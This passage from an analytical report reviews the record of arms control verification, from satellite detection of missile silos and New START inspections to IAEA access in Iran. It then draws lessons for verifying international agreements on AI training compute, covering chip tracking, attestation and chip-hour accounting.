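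Work seems to have begun at Yumen around March 2020, about 15 months before the field was publicly detected, and at Hami around March 2021, about 5 months before detection. Morić and Korda conclude that silo construction is extraordinarily hard to hide, which seems right at least for large fields. The pictures did not show how many silos would hold missiles. Lewis suggested that China might move a smaller number of missiles among them, and an image of a closed silo cannot rule that out. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 silos.

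### Who can see the pictures

Governments have always had some control over commercial imagery. The United States can restrict what companies collect and sell under its licences. In October 2001 the Pentagon's mapping agency instead bought exclusive rights to IKONOS pictures of Afghanistan. In March 2025 the United States cut Ukraine off for several days from a service that supplied it with commercial images.

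The largest restrictions so far followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet delays new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours, but not those of Iran |
| 9 March | Planet lengthens the delay to 14 days and adds Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 5 April | Planet says it will withhold images of Iran and the wider conflict region indefinitely, back to 9 March |
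| Early July | Planet reopens its images of Iran, while limits remain for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza |
| 13 July | The European Union approves a 24-hour delay for its Copernicus images of the Gulf |

Planet did not say in its first message whether the US government had asked for the delay, according to TRT World's *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours*. In The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, a spokesperson called the 14-day hold "Planet's decision", made after talking to experts inside and outside government. By April the company was acting on a US government request, according to Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*.

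The other large American supplier, Vantor (formerly Maxar), limited who could order new images or buy old ones. It said no government had required this, but a formal order may not have been necessary. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) cites the researcher Ollie Ballinger, who notes that the US government is these companies' largest customer.

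The companies had a serious reason for the limits, because Iran was attacking American bases and could have used fresh pictures to choose targets. But the companies' pictures had also embarrassed the US government. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) reports that they helped show that a strike on 28 February had badly damaged a school in Minab, where Iran says 175 people died. They also showed more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the limits worked, because Chinese and other suppliers quickly offered pictures of the same places.

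European newsrooms turned to Copernicus, whose free images are much coarser. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reports that careful analysis of Copernicus radar data can sometimes replace sharper commercial pictures, for example in estimating damage to buildings. The European Union then delayed some Copernicus images too, after an American request that The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf* dates to 26 May. The 24-hour delay matters little to someone studying a construction site. Al Jazeera's *بطلب أمريكي* (2026) adds that the affected area lies in the Gulf of Oman, on the shipping routes to the Strait of Hormuz, and that the decision gave no end date.

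Planet released about 250,000 images when it reopened its archive of Iran, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. That article says the images show damage at nearly 800 military sites, but LB.ua's *BBC* (2026) gives nearly 800 as the number of sites to which Planet reopened access. By November, the company had only partly restored access to the rest of the Middle East.

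The episode showed the risk to arms control of relying on companies in one country. Governments with their own satellites could still see Iran, but researchers, journalists and smaller states lost much of their ability to check those governments' claims.

### A missile developed after the inspectors left

Russia developed the 9M729 cruise missile after the INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that the work had probably begun by the mid-2000s. The treaty's ban began at a range of 500 kilometres, but a country could test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In the American account, Russia first used a fixed launcher to fire the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres, then used a mobile launcher to fire it less than 500 kilometres. Either test alone could pass as legal, but together they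 showed that a mobile launcher could fire a missile with a banned range.

The United States accused Russia of a violation in July 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers a launcher and a missile container near Moscow, but they could not tell from these how far the missile could fly. The United States kept its evidence secret, so other governments had to trust Washington or use their own intelligence. Ukrainian officials said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which would mean the Russian figure was false.

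INF inspectors probably would not have discovered the missile if their visits had continued. They could visit only listed sites, and the treaty gave them no right to watch flight tests. Regular visits might have let them examine the missile once it reached a listed base, but Russia would have finished developing it by then.

### New START's missing counts

New START, which replaced START I, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each side could make up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. The US State Department counted 328 inspections before the two governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The two sides together made about 36 a year, nearly their whole combined quota.

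Inspectors counted re-entry vehicles much as they had under START, and the system had gaps. After the Americans named a base, Russia had an hour to lock it down, which American inspectors found was often long enough for mobile launchers to leave. Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on American Trident missiles could conceal extra warheads.

In August 2022 Russia refused to restart inspections under New START. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, accusing the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" while trying to get into Russian nuclear facilities. Both countries then stopped the treaty's data exchanges and notifications, although they still announced missile launches to each other under a 1988 agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and its ban on interfering with satellite monitoring expired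 too.

The main loss was knowledge of how many warheads each missile carried. Suppose that 5 per cent of a country's missiles secretly carried more warheads than declared. Inspectors who checked ten missiles at random in a year would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With sixty checks, the chance would be about 95 per cent. Each side missed roughly sixty such checks between the pause and the treaty's end.

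In January 2025 the US State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that governments can detect significant violations without inspectors. It is good evidence that they can do so for launchers, which satellites can count. But in the same assessment, the department said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspectors could not have counted every warhead either, but they would have given analysts fresh samples for their estimate.

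### Iran's uranium

Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, IAEA inspectors worked in Iran almost every day. The agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade. According to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*, this would in theory be enough for about ten bombs. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, which gives a similar figure.

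In November 2025, inspectors could still visit some undamaged sites, but not the bombed plants at Fordow and Natanz. After the second war began in February 2026, access shrank further. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September and nowhere else. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

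The IAEA said in a report of 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* explains that the agency does not know the location of the 440.9 kilograms or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The agency has lost continuity of knowledge, the inspectors' term for the unbroken record that seals, cameras and repeated visits provide.

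That record will be hard to rebuild even if inspectors return. If they find 90 per cent of the highly enriched stock, the missing tenth will contain about 26 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb. Iran could say that the bombing scattered or buried it. To test that explanation, inspectors would have to measure contaminated rubble and estimate how much uranium it once held.

Satellites have helped only a little. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. The bombing began that morning, and nobody has inspected the plant since. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stores uranium. Satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels, but not what they carried or whether the plant was finished.

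Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Both wars followed IAEA findings, but this does not show that the agency helped to plan them. The United States increased Iran's suspicions by offering a $20 million reward for information about the nuclear programme, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, promised to protect confidential information and proposed a gradual return. He reported that Iran had ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances".

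### Inspection without inspectors

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda published their proposal in November 2025, three months before New START expired. They wanted the United States and Russia to keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and replace inspectors with "cooperative technical means", in which each country would show its weapons to the other's satellites. Earlier treaties had used the idea on a small scale. New START, for example, required a country that scrapped a bomber to cut it up and leave the pieces outdoors for at least 60 days.

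To check a silo, the inspecting country would name it and set a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed. To let warheads be counted, the host would remove the cover from the missile's front end and leave the re-entry vehicles visible from above. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes. Radar satellites would monitor an air base in all weather, software would count the aircraft, and a high-resolution camera would read the codes on the next clear day.

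Stored warheads would be harder to monitor. The authors suggest covering the access roads with compacted sand or laying chains across them, so that passing lorries would leave marks that radar could detect. They accept that this part of their system might still need inspectors, who would first confirm that sites declared empty hold no warheads.

Satellite checks would disrupt a base less than visits do, so governments might allow more of them than visits. With 50 a year instead of ten, the chance of finding one of the 5 per cent of missiles with extra warheads would rise from 40 to about 92 per cent. The host would also reveal less, because a camera hundreds of kilometres away cannot measure a warhead's construction or composition.

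But several things would remain unknown:

- A satellite cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so a count would give only an upper limit. New START, like START, let inspectors check supposed decoys with radiation detectors.
- At a resolution of 30 centimetres, it may be impossible to tell whether an open silo or launch tube is loaded. In one commercial picture of a submarine, five bumps in the open tubes could be missile canisters or just water seals. Sharper government satellites might settle such cases, unless the host had put in a convincing dummy.
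- A few warheads could leave storage unnoticed. This matters most for Russia's shorter-range weapons, which no treaty limits and which American and independent estimates put at 1,000 to 2,000.

The paper says in one place that its system could match New START's transparency, and in another that it would at first be less likely to detect cheating. The second claim is easier to believe, because satellites could replace much of what inspectors did to check launchers but would provide weaker warhead counts. The paper also expresses hope that governments could use commercial images to make violations public, but the restrictions of 2026 suggest that such images may be unavailable when relations are at their worst.

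A bigger difficulty is the plan's assumption that inspectors were the main obstacle. In 2023 Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, which it could have continued without letting Americans onto its bases. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, so Russia may still have seen some value in them. But agreeing to a limit is much easier than opening a silo whenever a rival asks, and a government that had stopped sending lists of its missiles might well refuse to open its silos.

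## Whether evaders adapted faster than inspectors

Inspectors usually caught up with evaders when a violation still produced something measurable and inspectors could get close enough to measure it. They did much worse when a government hid the violation inside ordinary industry or kept inspectors out. In those cases, better instruments helped little until the politics changed.

### How long violations stayed hidden

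The table gives two delays for each case, because outsiders often suspected a violation years before they could confirm it. Both delays start from the first breach of an agreement where that date is known, so Biopreparat's start in 1975 rather than at its founding. Several start dates are approximate.

| Case | Start | First outside suspicion | Confirmation | What revealed it | Lag to suspicion; to confirmation |
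|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 1975 | 1975 | 1989 (Soviet defector); 1992 (Yeltsin) | Defector | Under 1 year; 14 to 17 years |
| Iraq's enrichment | Early 1980s | Mid-1991 for the calutron sites | July 1991 | Access after a lost war | About 9 years for both |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 or earlier | July 1983 | October 1989 | Satellite pictures | 2 years or more; 8 or more |
| Natanz and earlier enrichment tests | 1999 (first admitted test) | August 2002 | October 2003 | Opposition group, then particle samples | 3 years; 4 years |
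| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007 at the latest | 2011 (IAEA) | Israeli intelligence | About 6 years; about 10 years |
| Fordow | 2007 or earlier | Secret, but before 2009 | September 2009 | Western intelligence | Unknown; 2 years or more |
| 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s | Secret, but by July 2014 | Russia still disputes it | American intelligence | At most about 9 years; none agreed |
| Syria's undeclared chemical weapons | 2013 | April 2014 | May 2026 | Samples raised doubts; a change of government led to the weapons | Under 1 year; over 12 years |

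Suspicion first arose within about three years in four of the six cases where its date is public. Confirmation took much longer, a median of about nine years across the seven confirmed cases.

Part of that delay was political. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The quiet handling of Biopreparat in 1990 fits that argument, but Krasnoyarsk does not, because the United States went public within six months of finding the radar and the Soviet government caused the rest of the delay. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) cites research showing that states also hesitate to reveal cheating when doing so would expose their intelligence sources and methods.

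Routine inspection revealed none of the eight. Baker finds that the IAEA identifies suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and that it seems to have no substitute for them. Inspectors are still useful after a tip because, Baker suggests, other governments are more likely to believe an international agency than a rival's intelligence service.

The delays in the table probably understate how long programmes stay secret, because the table omits programmes that nobody has found. If several programmes start together and each has a 10 per cent chance of discovery every year, the true average delay is ten years. But a table compiled after ten years would include only the 65 per cent found by then, and their average delay would be about 4.6 years.

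### Weakening a signature

Test-ban negotiators worried from 1959 about decoupling, which muffles an underground explosion. By the calibration used above for North Korea's tests, the best decoupling on record made the ground motion about 24 times weaker. Seismologists more than made up for this, as the ground motion from events they struggled to classify was over 100 times weaker in 2002 than in the early 1970s. But they needed about four decades and stations much closer to the test sites. A small muffled test can still escape identification, and the disputed event of June 2020 was in that size range.

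Nuclear testers got better at containing radioactive gas faster than inspectors got better at detecting it. American engineers almost ended accidental releases from underground tests after 1970, though they did so for safety rather than to deceive anyone. Even better xenon detectors cannot detect gas that stays underground.

India learned to hide its preparations at Pokhran less than three years after the American warning of 1995. To catch up, the Americans mainly needed faster analysis rather than better cameras.

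### Moving to less visible technology

Inspectors took 22 years to catch up with multiple-warhead missiles, from SALT I in 1972 until START took effect in 1994. Counting the warheads was simple once inspectors could enter the bases, but permission to enter was hard to get.

Inspectors have found it harder to respond to the move from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges, because no publicly known sensor can reliably find a small centrifuge plant from a distance. They have had to look for the people and factories behind the plant instead. The Additional Protocol gave them a way to do this in 1997, more than 30 years after the first American warning about small secret plants.

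The older safeguards were badly prepared for this change. Baker lists the explanations that experts have offered, usually with little evidence:

- Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them.
- They thought most countries could not build all the plants needed to make their own nuclear fuel.
- They considered wide access for inspectors politically impossible.
- They knew of no good way for the IAEA to find a hidden plant.

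Centrifuges made the second assumption much less safe. The agreements also changed slowly, because each country had to accept the Additional Protocol separately. Evaders are still ahead here, at least of anyone searching from outside the country.

### Hiding within legitimate industry

After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was exposed in 1991, governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, which would have let inspectors into the neighbouring buildings that Iraq had used. The IAEA could make some changes sooner because, according to Baker, it already had the authority to take environmental samples and to demand earlier information about new plants, but had not been using it. Years before he became head of the agency, Rafael Grossi compared Iraq's effect on safeguards to Chernobyl's effect on nuclear safety.

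Nuclear inspectors also had few materials to track. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, and obtaining them in weapons-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Chemical inspectors have far more to track, and their routine factory visits only partly address this.

In biology, inspectors have not caught up at all. More than 50 years after the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, they still have no right to visit the plants of an agency like it.

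### Restricting access

A government does not have to fool inspectors' instruments if it refuses to let the inspectors in, as North Korea did in 1993 and Russia did at its military biological institutes. Several other agreements had collapsed by the time Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe among them.

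Satellites can replace only part of what inspectors do, so the main remedy for denied access has been political change. Inspectors gained access to Iraq after a military defeat, to Soviet missile bases after Gorbachev took power, and to Assad's remaining chemical weapons after rebels overthrew him. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) makes the related argument that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

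Refusal is also tempting because the punishment is uncertain. Ifft thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification, and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples.

### The record of the strongest systems

Baker sorts nuclear agreements into three groups and finds that the strongest widely used verification system in each has had no known major failure. These systems are IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the verification systems of the INF, START I and New START treaties, and the worldwide test-ban network. Some weaker earlier systems failed. The older IAEA safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

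The older safeguards did better at protecting declared material, which was their main purpose. Baker finds no attempt to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards, though Iraq's wartime plan to seize its reactor fuel came close.

Baker's finding looks correct, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because it cannot count violations that nobody has discovered. Baker replies that governments often want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, so they have a reason to reveal them, and that new leaders sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid. This argument is fairly persuasive for finished nuclear arsenals, although Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. It is less persuasive for a few extra warheads or a programme that stops short of a weapon, because a government gains little by announcing either.

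Few governments have tried to beat the strong systems, either:

- The three missile treaties produced one accusation of serious secret cheating, over the 9M729. It came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect and 13 years after its inspections ended. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate.
- Baker counts Iran as the only country known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying the Additional Protocol, though Iran denies seeking them. Inspectors found processed uranium at three suspected sites, after tips about at least some of them. It is not clear how long the IAEA took to discover the activity.
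- The test-ban network detected all six North Korean tests, but these were not attempts to cheat, because North Korea has not signed the treaty and did not hide them.

A system that has caught all three serious attempts it faced may still be mediocre, since one that catches only half of all violations has a one in eight chance of catching three in a row. The IAEA itself is cautious, and for 2021 it was still evaluating whether there were undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol.

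Syria's chemical weapons, which are outside Baker's nuclear sample, are a harder test. Inspectors there had unusually wide formal powers, but the government still kept undeclared bombs until it fell.

### When proof exposes other secrets

A government may refuse inspectors even when it is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the access needed to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

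Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. The watching state can respond to cheating with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. In slightly simplified notation, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal that a cheating state would lose, G is the gain from becoming armed, k is the cost of trying, and δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the expected loss from cheating, so each deal needs some minimum level of monitoring.

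If satellites and spies can provide that minimum of information, the two states can make a deal without inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in SALT I. Otherwise the watched state has to allow inspections. But if the watching state learns too much, it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Suppose a deal needs at least a 60 per cent chance of detection, and inspections become too revealing above 70 per cent. The two states can agree on a level in between. If the inspected buildings also hold other secrets, that upper limit might fall to 50 per cent, and then no level of inspection meets both conditions. In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat.

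Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their clearest example. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein while inspectors sought access to his palaces and to the office that handled his personal security. That office had also concealed weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such places, and recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

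The argument also fits Iran's refusal of full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. But a government might refuse inspection to hide a weapon or to hide where its leader sleeps, and inspectors cannot use the theory to tell which.

The model fits Biopreparat less well. Satellites could not verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaty had no inspections, so under the model the two superpowers should not have agreed to it. They may have agreed because American officials thought biological weapons had too little military value for cheating to matter. The model also assumes that successful arming becomes known at once, which Biopreparat contradicts, and that monitoring never produces false alarms, which the American intelligence on Iraq in 2002 contradicts.

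Vaynman later applied the argument to new monitoring technology. Better satellites make deals easier because they need no permission from the other side. Inspection equipment helps if the host can check exactly what it records, but the X-ray machine at Votkinsk was a problem because the host could not. Technology that improves concealment makes cheating harder to detect and deals harder to reach. Centrifuges, for example, made secret plants harder to find and increased the access inspectors need, which makes a government less likely to agree.

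### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley summarises, look at how two features of a technology affect the chances of an agreement. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and industry use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see. Missiles in silos are easy to distinguish and have few other uses. Biotechnology is hard to distinguish and present throughout legitimate industry, so inspectors need a lot of access, and every visit risks exposing unrelated secrets.

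Civilian uranium enrichment is hard to distinguish from military enrichment, but it is fairly isolated from a country's army and the rest of its industry. A country can therefore show inspectors an enrichment plant without revealing much about either, which helps to explain why so many countries accepted nuclear inspectors.

Military and civilian technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart. When talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, the Soviet space and missile programmes shared rockets and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos and looked different from space rockets. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, but this separation probably helped too. Satellites became harder to classify as their uses multiplied, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

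Biopreparat fits Vaynman and Volpe's argument best, and the Iraqi and Iranian enrichment programmes fit it reasonably well. Syria's hidden bombs do not, because a bomb built to carry sarin could not be mistaken for a civilian product. The inspectors' problem was that they did not know where the bombs were. The distinction between civilian and military use also explains little about the Krasnoyarsk radar or the 9M729 missile, because the radar's legality depended on its location and purpose, and the missile's on its range.

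## What the record suggests for AI verification

An AI agreement would probably focus on training, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. For large training runs, these chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and need a building to house them, all of which outsiders can look for. An agreement could cap the compute used in a run, require governments to declare large runs in advance, or require developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely.

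*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks familiar to nuclear inspectors. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work matched its description, and that nobody was doing undeclared work, whether in spare hours at a known data centre, in a hidden one, or on many small groups of chips linked together. Doing both would not prove that the agreement's rules made anyone safer, because a dangerous model can pass every agreed test if the tests are poor.

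The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work towards superintelligent AI, has drafted one of the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have inspectors monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility.

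If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. But 100 such groups, each within the limit, could together reach the upper threshold in about two weeks, or somewhat longer in practice because chips in different places exchange data slowly.

### What exists and what is missing

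| Method | What states could use now | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Pictures of large data centres and estimates of their electricity use | A way to tell what the chips are computing |
| Chip inventories | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | A full count of chips already sold, and protection against smuggling |
| Chips that report their location | A method that works in principle | Chips that a state cannot tamper with |
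| Monitoring equipment inside data centres | Physical access, if the host agrees | Suitable sensors and network taps, and software to interpret their data |
| Chips that attest to their use | Security features in some chips already on sale | Protection against a determined government |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | All three, with long precedent | Any reliable estimate of how often they would work |

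The table draws mainly on the 2025 study and on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which found that most methods needed years of research but physical inspections could begin at once.

Satellites would play a smaller role in verifying an AI agreement than they did in SALT I. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers can spread one training run over many sites. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start counting at the factory. Nuclear inspectors came to a similar view of centrifuge plants.

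A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if an answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place, which is the main weakness Scher and Thiergart identify.

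Attestation would go further by having the chip record which program and model it ran. Approved software running in a sealed part of the chip would compare this record with the declaration, so the inspecting country would learn whether the two matched without seeing the model or its data. Some commercial chips already have similar features, which cloud companies use to protect customers' data, but these may not withstand a government that has the chip and years to work on it.

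Trust in the manufacturer is another problem, because a chip might have a hidden function, as might the boxes proposed for checking warheads. Baker and colleagues list comparing a finished chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem.

Separate devices might avoid some of this, since both sides could examine them before they were attached to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in an enclosure and destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed network taps and tamper-proof enclosures among the things still to be designed or found.

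Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the data connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an outside connection that could carry only text. The group could answer users' questions, but it could not exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model jointly with other groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the software, much as the Americans at Votkinsk checked the factory's exit without going inside. This looks like one of the more practical ideas because it reveals so little.

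### Accounting for chip time

Inspectors could account for chips' working hours much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. The operator would log every job, and inspectors would check the log by repeating parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained hours were too few for a banned training run.

How accurate the logs must be depends on the limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or 2.6 per cent of the total. Inspectors who can account for 97 per cent of the centre's chip-hours therefore cannot rule out a violation. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plutonium plants. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a banned run would take more chip-hours than the centre has in 90 days, so much less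 accurate records would be enough.

Repeating the jobs requires trusted computers that do not yet exist, and an operator might design code or data to make a false log look right. Baker and colleagues call for tests that would expose such tricks.

### The case for preparing early

In 2023, before these more detailed designs appeared, Baker asked whether the obstacles to checking AI chips were worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome. He considered an obstacle manageable if some nuclear verification system had succeeded despite one at least as difficult.

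Baker argues that secrecy passes this test if researchers can develop inspections that protect models and data. States might dislike revealing where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. He argues that cost passes too. His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting large data centres at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards, provided that states can't use ordinary computer chips to get around the rules.

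The remaining obstacle is that AI inspectors have no legal powers or precedents to build on. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones. Safeguards began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends developing affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and setting up a limited verification system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to.

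The second recommendation fits the IAEA's experience after the discoveries in Iraq, when it could use its existing powers sooner than it could obtain new ones. But starting with a weak system is risky if the first serious violation does lasting damage. Baker notes that the nuclear programmes the older safeguards missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. The parties to an AI agreement might not have as much time to correct mistakes.

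His method is also limited because it compares the obstacles one at a time, whereas an AI agreement would have to overcome all of them together. States have disclosed their missile bases and let inspectors into chemical companies, which is encouraging, but they did so under separate treaties based on different bargains.

### Six layers

To avoid depending on any one method, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification in 2025, each able in principle to verify compliance without the others. The layers are security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but expect that a government could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done.

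If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, a violator would escape them all less than 2 per cent of the time. With only the three human layers, it would escape 12.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are probably too low, because the human layers are likely to fail together. A small and loyal group, like the few cleared staff at the Soviet biological institute Vector, could keep a secret from whistleblower programmes, interviewers and spies.

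Still, people and intelligence services exposed most of the secret programmes described in this report, and these layers need no new technology. But they have often taken years to expose a programme, and a training run may last only three months. In the earlier example, outsiders had a 27 per cent chance of discovering a three-year weapons programme in time. To have the same chance with a three-month training run, they would need a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each month.

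Daley makes the related point that other governments get no advance warning if they learn about a model only after someone has trained and copied it. He wants chips to report during the training run, and he also wants a fast procedure for challenging suspicious results and penalties that increase in steps.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley doubts that better technology will bring governments closer to an agreement. He considers a possible deal between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, and describes a loop that could undo it. Each government fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it limits what it shows. This leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets.

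AI could strengthen the loop because software that finds violations can also find other things in the same data. A series of reports containing only the words "no violation" might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The other side could also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools, so a cautious government has to consider what future software might reveal.

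In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms control and secrecy, a deal needed at least a 60 per cent chance of detection and became too revealing above 70 per cent. If better analysis reveals more secrets from each inspection, the upper limit might fall to 65 per cent. If opponents at home then persuade the government to insist on at least a 75 per cent chance of detection, no deal is possible, even though the monitoring has improved.

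This can happen, but the arms control record does not show that it usually does. Better satellites made SALT I possible. The dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk fits Daley's account better, yet experts settled it within weeks. Daley has no AI agreement on which to test his argument, which is best read as a warning about badly designed monitoring.

He proposes that engineers make it possible to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that the inspected country be able to check what information left the building. Researchers have tried a method of measuring and reducing leaks of this other information on six narrow verification tasks. Daley says these trials are far from proving that the method would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government, which he still considers conjecture. The limits on data connections between chips would be a good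 place to start, because checking them collects almost nothing that could leak.

### Dual use, pay and speed

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification provisions from 33 treaties during a two-day workshop in April 2026. They found that countries inspected each other directly in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases, while 47 per cent of the multilateral ones used inspectors from an international organisation. Those organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. They therefore propose an AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor power, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. The proposal is only an outline, and the inspectorate's members would still have to agree on what counts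 as unusual.

They also list three ways AI differs from earlier arms control. One is that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous instead of testing for a banned substance. Inspectors who count missiles don't face this problem, but chemical and biological inspectors know it well.

Pay is a more unusual problem. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to one paper. An inspectorate could afford to compete at the lower end, since paying 100 people $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about the price of 1,600 H100s in 2025. Persuading governments to pay international officials that much might be harder. Many jobs would not require senior engineers, as anyone can learn to count chips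 or check seals, but judging whether a log is false probably would.

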